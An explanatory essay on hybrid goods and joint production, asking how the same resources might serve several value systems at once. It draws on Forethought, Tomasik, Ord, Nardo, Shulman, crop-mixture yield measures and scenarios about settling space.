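# Using the same resources to satisfy several value systems at once

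## What it means for one use of resources to serve several value systems

A value system is a way of ranking outcomes by how good they are. A person, a group or an AI can hold one. Holders of different value systems often have to draw on the same resources, such as a valley, a charity's budget or, in writing about the far future, whole galaxies. They can split the resources, so that each part serves only one value system, or they can look for joint production, which means using the same resources to satisfy two or more of the value systems.

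In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different moral views could still reach a very good future, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give an example of joint production. Hedonists care only about bliss. Objective list theorists think certain things are good for a person whether or not that person enjoys them, and they might value wisdom most. If the two groups split the resources, half would support beings who are blissful but perhaps not wise, and half would support beings who are wise but perhaps not blissful. They could instead agree to create one society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If making people wiser barely reduces their bliss, and vice versa, each group gets nearly as much of what it values as it would if it controlled all the resources.

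Forethought calls two views resource-compatible when some use of the same resources would almost fully satisfy both. The views need not agree about anything, since the best use on one view may be mostly worthless on the other. The shared use produces a hybrid good, which scores well on several value systems even if the holders of each would have preferred something else. For example, the blissful sage, a mind that is both wise and blissful, is probably nobody's first choice. A hedonist choosing alone would presumably drop the wisdom and use the resources it required for more bliss. The essay presents the case as a possibility and does not estimate how blissful a wise mind could be.

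The philosophers Wall and Sobel use the phrase "hybrid goods" in a different sense in *Hybrid Goods* (2024). They apply it to elements of one person's well-being whose value comes partly from that person's own attitudes and partly from objective features. Hybrid goods in the sense used here also differ from consensus goods, which everyone in a group values at least a little, no matter who produces them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the end of factory farming as an example of a consensus good.

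In a second case, from Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Suppose someone finds a design for staples with room inside for paperclips, but no design fits staples inside paperclips. The staple maker could then make some paperclips too, but by default it would not bother, which gives it something to bargain with. How far this counts as joint production depends on whether the agents are short of space or steel. Nesting saves space, because a paperclip inside a staple takes up no extra room, but it saves no steel, because the paperclip still needs its own wire.

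Joint production is an older idea in economics than in ethics. John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, observed that two commodities sometimes have "a joint cost of production". Coal-gas and coke come from the same material in the same operation, and producing either one alone would cost as much as producing both. Mill counted mutton and wool as an example "in a more partial sense". One reason for the qualification, given in Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890), is that farmers can alter the proportions of the two. When foreign wool came into England, breeders crossed and selected their sheep for heavy meat at an early age and accepted somewhat worse wool. Marshall thought very few pairs of joint products cost exactly as much together as one of them would alone.

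Both of Marshall's observations carry over to hybrid goods. Designers can often make a hybrid good favor one value system or the other, and serving the second usually means serving the first less well. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a gasworks produces coke whether or not anyone wants it, whereas a society of blissful sages would probably exist only if somebody set out to build it.

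### Linear and bounded value systems

How much anyone gains from joint production depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear value system, twice the resources, equally well used, give twice the value. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025), a companion essay, estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest empty would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Someone with a linear view who gives up half the galaxies therefore loses half the possible value, however well the other half is used.

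On a bounded value system, value approaches a ceiling as resources grow. Suppose, for example, that R units of resources achieve R/(R + 1) of the ceiling. Then 1 unit achieves 50% of it, 9 units achieve 90%, and 99 units achieve 99%. Someone with this value system who owns 100 units and gives away 50 goes from 99.0% of the ceiling to 98.0%.

This matters only if the available resources can bring value close to the ceiling. If the 1 in the formula is replaced with 10,000, half of the 100 units yield 50.2% of what all 100 would yield, which is almost the same as in the linear case. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that any view that puts its ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole is nearly linear in this way, because humanity can change so little of that total that the curve is almost straight over the range humanity can affect.

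Two groups with low ceilings gain little from a hybrid good, because they can split the 100 units evenly and each get almost all the value it could have had. If only one of them has a low ceiling, it can take 9 units and leave 91 to the other, so a hybrid good again adds little. Joint production can add the most when both value systems are linear and their holders want the same resources, because then every unit that one side receives under a split is lost to the other.

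### Relative yield and the relative yield total

Comparing a hybrid good with a split takes a measure that works for values with no common unit. Plant scientists had the same difficulty with mixed pastures, where a gram of one grass is not interchangeable with a gram of another. De Wit and van den Bergh (1965), in *Competition between herbage plants*, got round it by growing each species alone as well as in the mixture. If a species yields O in the mixture and M by itself, its relative yield is O/M. The relative yield total for species a and b is the sum:

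RYT = O_a/M_a + O_b/M_b

De Wit and van den Bergh's own experiment shows what a total of 1 means. They planted perennial ryegrass and sweet vernal grass in pots, separately and together, and clipped them eight times, every three weeks. At the fifth harvest, the relative yield of the ryegrass in four mixtures ranged from 0.42 to 0.72, but the two grasses' relative yields always added up to between 0.94 and 1.07. Whatever one grass gained, the other lost, and de Wit and van den Bergh call such species mutually exclusive. The grasses grew in the same soil but only divided it between them, so putting two things in one place is evidently not enough for joint production.

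In *Coexistence of plant species by niche differentiation*, van den Bergh and Braakhekke interpret other totals for pairs of species. A total near 2 means that each species grows as if it were alone in the pot. A total between 1 and 2 suggests that the plants' needs partly overlap. The total can exceed 2 when each species helps the other, and can fall below 1 when one poisons the other or infects it with a disease.

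Agronomists who study mixed cropping call the same sum the land equivalent ratio. Van der Werf, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Performance of Crop Species Mixtures and Pure Stands*, give the example of a farm where a hectare of maize alone yields 12 tonnes and a hectare of soybean alone yields 3. A hectare of both together yields 9 tonnes of maize and 1.5 of soybean. The relative yields, 0.75 and 0.50, add up to 1.25. A farmer who grew the crops separately would need 1.25 hectares to match that harvest, so the mixture saves 20% of the land.

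The total adds relative yields, not tonnes. Garcia-Barrios and Dechnik-Vazquez (2021), in *How Multispecies Intercrop Advantage Responds to Water Stress*, warn that a total above 1 can therefore go with a smaller harvest overall. Suppose the mixed hectare of maize and soybean instead yielded 4.2 tonnes of maize and 2.7 of soybean. The relative yields would be 0.35 and 0.90, and the total would still be 1.25. But the mixed hectare would produce 6.9 tonnes, against 7.5 from a hectare divided equally into a maize plot and a soybean plot. The mixture would still save land for anyone who wants that particular combination of crops, but it would be a poor choice for someone who only wants the largest harvest by weight.

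The same definitions apply to value systems. Under a given value system, the relative yield of a use of resources is its value divided by the value of the best use of the same resources. The relative yield total is the sum of the relative yields over all the value systems served. Suppose that groups A and B have linear value systems and want the same resources, and that neither sees any value in the other's favourite use. If A receives a share s of the resources and B receives the rest, their relative yields are s and 1 − s, so the total is 1 however they split the resources.

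Suppose a hybrid design gives A 80% of what A could get from the whole stock and gives B 60% of what B could get from it. The total is 1.4, so a split would need 1.4 times the resources to give both sides as much. With the existing stock, a split that gave A 80% would leave B with 20%, a third of what B gets from the hybrid.

A graph can show these outcomes with A's relative yield on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which neither side can do better without the other doing worse. If the two sides can only split the resources, the frontier is a straight line from (1, 0), where A has everything, to (0, 1), where B does. Tomasik draws the same kind of line for two factions that fight over total control. When their values are mutually exclusive and neither minds risk, a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources is worth as much to a faction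 as a two-thirds chance of winning them all.

The hybrid lies beyond that line, at (0.8, 0.6). Linear groups can also split the resources between the hybrid and one side's favourite use, so the new frontier runs straight from (0, 1) to the hybrid, turns a corner, and runs straight to (1, 0). If the designers can choose from many hybrids, some tilted toward A and some toward B, the frontier has more corners and begins to look like a curve that bows outward.

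The mixed outcomes matter because a total above 1 does not guarantee that both sides are better off. Suppose B starts with 70% of the resources. B would then lose by putting everything into the hybrid, which brings B only 60%. The two sides can still do better than the split if they hold back a quarter of the resources for B's favourite use.

| Use of the resources | A's relative yield | B's relative yield | Total |
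|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 30% to A and 70% to B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Everything to the hybrid | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Three quarters to the hybrid, one quarter to B's favourite | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.3 |

In the last row, B has as much as it had under the split, and A has twice what it had under the split. Reserving slightly less than a quarter of the stock for the alternative to the hybrid would leave B worse off than under the split, while reserving slightly more would leave both better off.

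The yields are unequal in the example of staples with room for paperclips. Suppose the roomy design doesn't reduce the number of staples the maker can produce, and a stock of these staples holds half as many paperclips as the same resources would make directly. The relative yields are then 1 for staples and 0.5 for paperclips, a total of 1.5.

A total above 1 indicates joint production only under the conditions set out above, where the value systems are linear and their holders want the same resources. The two groups with low ceilings each took 50 units and had a relative yield of 0.99. Their total is 1.98, even though they split the stock and no unit served both groups.

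### What the measure assumes

A fraction of the best possible value makes sense only if the value system assigns numbers to outcomes on a scale with a zero. A ranking from worst to best is not enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill confine their analysis to views that can compare any two prospects, including gambles, and that satisfy the other axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk. Such views can assign a number to every outcome. Their analysis excludes views on which some outcomes are not comparable, and relative yield has no clear meaning for those views either.

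The axioms fix the spacing of the numbers but don't determine where zero goes, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros. Moorhouse and MacAskill set 0 at human extinction with no worthy successor and 1 at a future about as good as humanity could hope for. Tomasik gives each side 0 for losing the contest and 100 for winning it. For relative yield, the natural zero is the value a system assigns to leaving the resources idle, and choosing a different zero changes the result. Suppose B rates the best use of the resources at 100 and the hybrid at 60. If B rates idle resources at 0, the hybrid's relative yield is 0.6. If B instead rates them at 20 because it values untouched wilderness, the hybrid adds 40 out of a possible 80, so its relative yield is 0.5 and the total relative yield for A and B drops from 1.4 to 1.3.

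Leaving resources idle and losing them to the other side both have zero value only when each side considers the other's favourite use worthless but harmless. A group that finds the other side's project repugnant would rather leave the resources idle, so the project has a negative relative yield for that group.

The measure doesn't require comparing value between systems. If every number on B's scale were multiplied by a million, B's relative yield would still be 0.6. Hedonists and lovers of wisdom can therefore use it without first agreeing how much wisdom is worth a given amount of bliss. For the same reason, a total of 1.4 doesn't mean that there is 40% more good in the world, and it doesn't show which design is fairer. A design that gave A a relative yield of 1 and B a relative yield of 0.45 would have a total of 1.45, which is higher than the hybrid's, but B would do better with half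 of the resources to itself.

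## What trade and a good division already achieve without shared use

Two factions can both gain a great deal from a compromise even if no resource serves both. They may want different resources, or care much more about their first few galaxies than about later ones, or prefer a safe share to a gamble on everything. They can also trade changes in behavior. Joint production should get credit only for what it adds to these gains.

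### Different tastes in resources

Tomasik imagines a contest for the future between a faction that wants paperclips and a faction that wants flourishing minds. The paperclip makers need planets, because steel is made from iron and carbon. The other faction needs stars to power the computers that would run its minds. If each side could expect to get some planets and some stars, the paperclip makers could trade their stars for the other faction's planets, and both would have more of what they want.

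Forethought describes a larger deal of this kind. Suppose most people hold common-sense ethical views, on which a very good society in a single galaxy would achieve most of the possible value. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other reachable galaxy, and both would get a future close to the best they could hope for. Neither group would have to design anything in its own region to satisfy the other.

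The value of a swap depends on how much tastes differ. Suppose there are equal amounts of two resources, and two factions with different favorites each value their favorite r times as much as the other resource. A faction with half of each resource gets 50% of the value it would get from owning everything. If the two swap until each holds all of its favorite, each gets r/(r + 1) of that value. This is 50% when r is 1, 67% when r is 2, and 99% when r is 100.

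Some differences that drive trade today might fade in a more advanced society. For example, investors with superintelligent advisers would disagree less about what shares will be worth. Forethought expects other differences to last. Some groups might want rocky planets they can live on, and others might want to preserve beautiful regions of space. A group that wants to help people who are alive now would give up later claims for earlier ones. Groups may also feel differently about a distant galaxy that aliens might already have settled. Forethought adds in a footnote that most of this bargaining would probably happen before anyone settled space, so the parties would be trading claims to galaxies, much as people now trade options and futures.

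### Diminishing returns and insurance

Factions that want exactly the same resources can still gain by dividing them instead of fighting. Suppose two factions are evenly matched, and the value each gets grows with the square root of its resources. If they fight for everything, each has an even chance of getting all or nothing, so its expected value is 50% of the value of having everything. If they split the resources equally, each gets √0.5, or about 71%, of that value.

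Tomasik compares this gain to insurance. The gain is relative to fighting, so factions that already hold secure halves get nothing more from it. Only one party needs to be cautious, just as an insurance company can profitably cover a customer's losses because it minds them less than the customer does. Suppose faction A has the square-root value system, faction B has a linear one, and a fight would give each an even chance of getting everything. A would prefer any guaranteed share above 25%, because √0.25 is 0.5, the expected value of fighting. B needs at least 50%. That leaves a quarter of the resources for them to bargain over.

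The effect is largest for people who want very little. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants only one immortal copy of herself. She has almost no chance of winning control of the future alone, but with a compromise, her chance of getting that copy is roughly the chance that the compromise goes through.

With increasing returns, the advice reverses. Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would then yield only a quarter of the value, so two such agents should toss a coin for all of it, which gives each an expected half of the value. Tomasik thinks agents like this are rare.

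### Exchanges of conduct

Parties can also trade changes in their behavior. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering, and she gives about $100 a year to poverty charities. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty. He doesn't think animals matter morally, but he likes vegetarian food and eats meat mainly because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, and Paul's change of diet results in several hundred dollars a year going to the poor.

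Both friends gain because each does something that is fairly easy for them and that the other cares about a lot. Paul's diet is not a hybrid good, since it helps the poor only because Victoria pays for it.

Moral trade is an exchange that each party thinks makes the world better by its own moral view. Ord defines it slightly differently, as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". This includes paying an indifferent person to give up meat, even if only the payer sees that as a moral improvement. It excludes two charities swapping a car for a website redesign, because their practical needs differ and they would trade even if they agreed about ethics. Trading planets for stars presumably counts, since the factions need different things only because they value different things. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) likewise separates moral tastes from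 tastes in consumption, and argues that divisive beliefs can themselves make an exchange possible.

In another of Ord's cases, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. They agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. The deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each regards the original donations as a net gain of $500 for their own side. Each should then accept if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. The money does end up serving both of them, but Oxfam is a consensus good that both already valued. The deal frees money for it by redirecting donations that would largely have cancelled out.

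Ord also considers two people who would get more done on one project together than on two apart, although each would slightly prefer working alone to joining the other's project. They can take turns, or toss a coin if the opportunity comes only once. Suppose each rates an afternoon alone at 10, an afternoon together on their own project at 25, and an afternoon together on the other's project at 9. The toss is worth 17 on average to each, compared with 10 for working alone, but the chosen project still serves only one person's aims.

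People have made few such exchanges in practice. During the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states trade votes. In 2000, a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader in return for a Nader supporter's vote for Gore in a swing state, where it had more chance of changing the result. Thousands of people posted offers. In 2012, a site called Repledge set out to cancel opposing political donations against each other and send the money to charity, but its operators took it down before any trades went through, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

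Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to the diet, which she can partly check. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which even Paul may not know.

### What a hybrid has to beat

Suppose two equally strong factions can fight for all the resources, split every resource evenly, or look for the best division. Somebody then offers them a hybrid use of the resources that serves each faction as well as having 80% of them to itself would. The table shows what each faction gets, as a percentage of what it could get with all the resources.

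| How value grows for both factions | Fight (expected) | Even split | Best division | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly, with the same resources | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| With the square root of the same resources | 50% | 71% | 71% | 89% |
| With the square of the same resources | 50% | 25% | 50%, by coin toss | 64% |
| Linearly, with tastes that differ 100 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 99% | 80% |

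Compared with the best division, the hybrid adds 30 percentage points in the first row, 18 in the second and 14 in the third. In the last row it leaves each side 19 points worse off. Anyone who compared it with an even split would think it added 30 points there too.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make that comparison in the Forethought essay, where they compare the hybrid with resources divided evenly "without the possibility of bargaining or trade". Excluding trade makes no difference in the first row, where the factions have nothing to trade, but elsewhere the hybrid can get credit for gains that a swap would have produced. The comparison is also odd because two groups that can agree to build a society of blissful sages can presumably also agree to swap planets for stars. A hybrid should therefore have to beat the best split after trade.

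Milder differences in taste reduce the gain from a hybrid without removing it. With a single resource, a split that gives A 80% leaves B with 20%, so the earlier hybrid, which gave A 80% and B 60%, tripled what B got. Now suppose there are two resources, and each faction values its favorite twice as much as the other. A can reach 80% by taking all of its own favorite and two-fifths of B's. B keeps three-fifths of its favorite, which is worth 40% to it, so the hybrid's 60% is only one and a half times what B gets from the split.

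### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

Tomasik's main example combines division with shared use. Deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most wild habitat. The two sides are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on everything within reach. Each side has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 50 to each on Tomasik's scale from 0 to 100.

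The welfarists then offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on. They will keep some of every species and add robot animals and simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that the deal is worth about 60 to each side.

Most of the offer divides resources between the ecologists and the welfarists. Removing insects and keeping large animals works because the two sides have different priorities: the ecologists care most about majestic species, and the welfarists care most about the amount of suffering. Keeping some of each species takes advantage of diminishing returns, since a small population provides most of the diversity that a large one would. Only the robots and simulations are meant to give both sides what they want from the same resources.

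Tomasik does not say how much of the rise from 50 to 60 comes from each part, but division could account for all of it. Suppose one group of species contains 40% of the suffering and 60% of what the ecologists value. If the two sides keep that group and remove the rest, each gets 60 without any robots.

The same holds for the curve that Tomasik uses to illustrate the possible deals:

D = 100 − A²/100

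Here A is the value to the welfarists and D the value to the ecologists. The two are equal at about 61.8, so each side gets that much instead of 50. Pure division can produce exactly this curve. Suppose the welfarists remove animals in order, starting with those whose loss matters least to the ecologists per unit of suffering removed. Removing the first 10% of the suffering could then lower D by 1 point, the first 50% could lower it by 25, and the last 10% alone could lower it by 19. A frontier that bows outward therefore doesn't prove joint production, although choosing among many hybrids would give it the same shape.

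### Division by kind of resource

Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* describes an extreme division of resources between mundane values, such as raising children or partying at the weekend, and exotic values, such as maximizing total well-being. The benefit of extra resources levels off at a human scale for mundane values, which mostly concern physical things in the near future. It keeps growing for exotic values, which apply equally to all times and to minds made of any material. Nearby resources could therefore go to mundane values, and distant galaxies and the far future to exotic ones.

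Nardo pictures shells around the Earth. The innermost is the familiar world, but without factory farming or extreme poverty. Farther out, people live for centuries, then redesign their bodies, then inhabit simulations. The outermost shells hold matter arranged for optimal welfare or for purposes nobody alive today would understand. In Nardo's example, each of two sides cares 100 times as much about its preferred kind of resource as about the other kind. Giving each side all of its preferred kind, instead of splitting both kinds equally, raises each side's score from 50.5 to 100, out of a possible 101.

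Nardo uses "resource compatibility" for values that want different resources, which is not what Forethought means by the term.

Nardo gives this outcome a chance of about 5%, which is the product of four estimates.

| Premise | Nardo's estimate | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources go to whoever values them most | 75% | Extinction, or an allocation that thwarts everyone's values |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence | 50% | One value system dominates, or AIs with alien goals compete for the stars |
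| The two still want different resources | 45% | Mundane values change and start to call for distant galaxies |
| The arrangement lasts | 30% | Nobody can enforce old contracts, or attack is easier than defense |

Nardo calls the multiplication naive, and it is correct only if each estimate already assumes the premises above it. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) supports the first estimate by arguing that markets can go on allocating goods efficiently in the far future. Nardo goes further and expects war to produce much the same division, because each side would fight hardest for what it values most. A commenter on the essay found this implausible and expected a war to end with one winner taking everything. The commenter also thought that Nardo had started from an attractive future and worked back to the arguments, and Nardo accepted this criticism as fair.

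The third premise matters most for judging hybrids, because any lasting compromise, with or without joint production, needs something like the other three. Nardo supports it by pointing out that some attachments can't expand. A believer who cares about Mecca or the Ganges gets nothing from a copy in another galaxy. But someone with modest wants might tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI would then compete for distant resources. People who want to outrank their neighbors might also compete for those resources, though Nardo replies that they would compete over what is expensive, and distant galaxies would be cheap.

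Division is also harder when each side objects to what the other does with its share. The same commenter imagined one person who sees the natural world as a hell of suffering and another who would find life in an AI-managed environment a kind of torture. Nardo replied that people with the first view usually care about suffering everywhere, so distant galaxies would matter more to them than the Earth. Nardo had no good answer for someone who cares most about ending suffering on Earth, but thought such people were rare.

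Contested holy places are a more common difficulty. Some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple were never rebuilt on the Temple Mount, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Both groups want the same ground, so giving each group a different kind of resource doesn't help. Joint production doesn't help either if the Temple can stand only where the mosque does.

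### Value systems that are cheap to satisfy

A bounded value system with a low ceiling hardly needs a hybrid. In the deal over the Milky Way, the utilitarians give up one galaxy in 20 billion, and a hybrid could at most give them that galaxy back. If a shared design used everywhere lowered the value of each galaxy by only a thousandth of one percent, they would lose as much as by giving up 200,000 galaxies. Even a million separate groups that wanted a galaxy each would take only 0.005% of the total. Forethought concludes that society should aim to give views like these the small share they need. How much good that does depends on how one weighs a modest ideal against a vast one, which is a question about moral uncertainty.

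Some bounded value systems are still hard to satisfy because they count good and bad things separately and put a ceiling only on the good. Forethought calculates that a civilization spread across 10²² stars could fall short of a mostly great future on such a view if it used one part in 10²² of its resources for something bad. People with this view could own the whole Milky Way and still care intensely about what happened elsewhere, so they would need to trade for changes in what others do. Tomasik suggests, for example, that people who want above all to prevent suffering could give stars and planets to other factions that agree to use slightly less efficient algorithms that don't suffer.

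Wants that look bounded may also become unbounded as people get richer. Someone who has had enough of ordinary comforts will turn to whatever still seems worth buying, perhaps thousands of happy copies of themselves or more galaxies than a rival owns. The Forethought essay concludes that the timing of a bargain matters. People who bargain now might be content with goods they soon have enough of, but once they are very rich, their remaining wants may grow linearly with resources.

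Great wealth has evidently not yet led billionaires to put most of their money toward altruistic aims, which is weak evidence about what happens to the surplus. By Forethought's figures, they own about $16 trillion, which would return $800 billion a year at 5%, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

In a later essay on moral public goods, Forethought predicts that people whose wants level off will trade most of their resources to people with linear value systems. The first group would prefer guaranteed resources near Earth to a larger claim on distant space that aliens might already occupy. Most of the universe would then belong to factions with linear value systems. If those factions wanted the same galaxies for the same reasons, no further trade or insurance could benefit one without harming another.

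## Designs that let the same resources serve two value systems

When two factions with linear value systems want the same galaxies, both can still gain if one design gives each most of what it wants. The design might add something small to a machine one faction would build anyway, or let one faction use a resource before the other does. It might replace something one side opposes with a substitute the other accepts, or create beings with traits that appeal to both.

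### A small addition to a probe

In 2012 Carl Shulman, whose ideas Tomasik draws on heavily, imagined two civilizations that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could keep the Locusts from taking nearly everything by expanding at almost full speed and waiting to produce welfare until they had reached the most distant galaxies.

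Both civilizations would send von Neumann probes, machines that fly to a star, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies onward. A probe would need an AI to guide it, star charts and a large library of technical knowledge. Shulman guessed that instructions to produce welfare later might add a billionth to this data. They could be very short if the probe only had to obey orders that would arrive behind the frontier. Engines, factories and shielding would account for far more of the probe's mass and construction time than the data, so the extra instructions might slow travel by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would affect travel times much more.

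The guess looks reasonable beside other estimates of what a probe might weigh. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilization that already spans many stars could launch probes to the whole reachable universe fairly easily. According to a LessWrong summary of their paper, 500 tons is a reasonable upper bound for the mass of a self-replicating probe, 30 grams would not be unreasonable, and a gram of crystal could hold all the world's data and a digital copy of everyone in Britain. Suppose a probe carries one gram of data and the welfare instructions add a billionth of a gram. For the 30-gram probe, that is about 3 parts in 100 billion of its mass, which is more than a trillionth. But even if speed fell in proportion to mass, the probe would be only a third of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years.

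The expansion of space limits the effect of this handicap, because it carries distant galaxies out of reach before the gap between faster and slower probes can grow large. If probes could travel without limit, the gap would reach a trillion light-years after a trillion trillion light-years of travel, and the faster probes would have surrounded the slower ones long before then. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that nothing sent from Earth today could ever reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. The distance a probe can cover is proportional to its speed, and the volume it can reach is proportional to the cube of that distance. A civilization that travels a trillionth more slowly therefore loses 3 trillionths of the volume, or about 6% of one galaxy out of 20 billion.

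Shulman was comparing rival fleets, but the argument implies that a single fleet could serve both civilizations. Locusts who only want to push the frontier outward would lose almost nothing by carrying the instructions, and the Eudaimonians would get the star systems that the frontier had passed. Tomasik mentions that a shared fleet would also prevent cheating. If all the factions agree on one payload before the first probes leave, and every probe carries it, no faction can settle more than its share.

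The Eudaimonians would mainly lose the resources that the probes burned to travel faster. The economist Robin Hanson calls this "burning the cosmic commons". In Shulman's extreme example, settlers take apart whole solar systems to build rockets that have a 1 in 10 trillion chance of catching up with the frontier. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to burn some resources too early on, when each new colony could found many others. They would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached, and could cut back well before then. Locusts who wanted speed no matter how much it used up, or who liked consuming resources for its own sake, would want to burn those galaxies as well. A shared fleet couldn't satisfy these Locusts and still leave anything for the Eudaimonians.

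Several people objected to Shulman's argument in the comments. Hanson agreed that a patient civilization could keep much of what it captured, but thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

Another commenter worried that a copying error could delete the welfare instructions from one probe, whose descendants might then spread slightly faster than the rest and take over the frontier. Shulman had argued that computers can resist such mutations far better than animals, because they can compare spare copies of their data and use error-correcting codes. These methods protect the instructions, but perhaps not how a learning machine interprets them. Tomasik thinks it would be very hard to preserve the goals of complex, rapidly changing AI systems for billions of years.

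A probe could also deteriorate without any change in its software. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, points out that machines with imprecise cutting and welding will build slightly worse machines. In Kowald's toy model, each generation of probes works 5% less well than the last, and a probe at 10% of its original function can no longer copy itself. The probes die out after about 45 generations and never get farther than 225 light-years from home. Kowald accepts that a precise enough design would avoid this, but doubts that anyone would pay for one, since even very long-lived builders would not live to see the results from distant stars. The Eudaimonians and the Locusts would both have a reason to pay, because both care about distant stars and both groups' probes would fail without such a design.

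The commenter who raised mutation also asked whether colonies would have to use all their resources for defense. Shulman answered that the distances between stars offer some protection. A threatened colony might have to give up plans to spread its energy use over trillions of years, but it could still use its resources quickly. The commenter also feared that the probes might be conscious, and that running out of energy might feel to them like starving to death. Shulman replied that probes would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation, so even if their experiences were about as bad as possible, they would matter little compared with the welfare that the settled systems could support. The commenter conceded having been somewhat too pessimistic.

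The commenter had also doubted that anyone would bother to add the instructions, since they would bring the builders no personal benefit. Shulman thought the builders would have an incentive to add them. Launching the first probes would take an enormous effort, and few people would support machines that only copied themselves. Probes that could later provide defense, send back information or create things people valued would attract more support, so adding the instructions would help to fund the probes.

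### One use after another

The shared fleet uses each star system first for material to build new probes and later to support happy people. A sequence like this is joint production only if the earlier use leaves the resource usable.

Suppose A and B have linear value systems. If both want to burn the same stock of fuel, they can only split it, even if they take turns. But if A can get everything it wants while using up only 5% of the fuel, B can then use the rest for a relative yield of 0.95, bringing the total to 1.95. Using the stock in sequence does better than splitting it when A's relative yield is larger than the fraction of the stock A uses up.

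Some resources can be used only once. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) discusses negentropy, the resource that ultimately limits computation. Negentropy is roughly the amount by which a system falls short of complete disorder. Computers make occasional errors, and erasing one bit of error uses up one bit of negentropy. Two groups that both want as much computation as possible therefore can't use the same negentropy, even at different times. They can share matter, because the same atoms can store one group's data and later the other's.

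Bennett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to art on the scale of a galaxy, where the unavoidable loss in moving matter into place would come from friction. If the friction is slight, a group that wants a vast sculpture could enjoy it for a while and then hand over nearly all the negentropy to a group that wants to run computers. The arrangement fails if the sculptors want their work to stand forever, or if they promise to hand it over and then refuse.

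The paper mainly answers Anders Sandberg and colleagues, who suggested that alien civilizations might be lying dormant until the universe gets colder, and estimated that the same energy could then power up to 10³⁰ times as much computation. Bennett and colleagues reply that waiting helps a civilization only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Until then, it can transfer its waste entropy to matter that it controls. It "eats the seed corn" only if it releases that entropy into the background radiation of space too early. Shulman's threatened colony would therefore lose less by hurrying than was assumed in the reply to the commenter.

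Waiting can still hurt the group that goes second, because galaxies keep moving out of reach. Suppose one group wants all of humanity's industry to serve people on Earth for a time, and another wants to use it to settle distant galaxies. By Ord's figures, the second group loses about 0.02% of the galaxies if it waits a million years and 0.2% if it waits 10 million, which is little enough that taking turns serves both groups very well. It loses about 20% if it waits a billion years and about 80% if it waits 10 billion.

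The resource can also run down while the first group is using it. Suppose one group wants to admire an untouched star for 10 billion years, and another wants the star's energy. A star like the Sun would burn out before the second group got its turn. The smallest red dwarfs burn for trillions of years, so if the star is one of these and burns steadily, the second group loses less than 1% of the fuel. Taking turns then does more than divide the star's lifetime between the groups, because the second group wants fuel, and almost all of it is left.

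### Substitutes

A substitute keeps the features one side values and drops the ones the other side opposes. In Tomasik's deal between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, the robot animals and simulations are meant for ecologists who only want the spectacle of wildlife. Designers could switch off the robots' capacity to suffer at certain moments, such as when a predator eats them. The simulations could skip the computations that produce suffering.

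The welfarists would probably not get everything they want, because Tomasik expects that the robots would have to suffer somewhat to function. Designers could reduce this suffering by using more humane algorithms, or by leaving out predators, which would spare the other robots fear and pain. If the robots also didn't compete for resources, they wouldn't need to outwit each other and could manage with simpler minds. But each of these changes makes the robots less like wild animals. Leaving out predators, for example, would disappoint an ecologist who enjoys watching wolves hunt.

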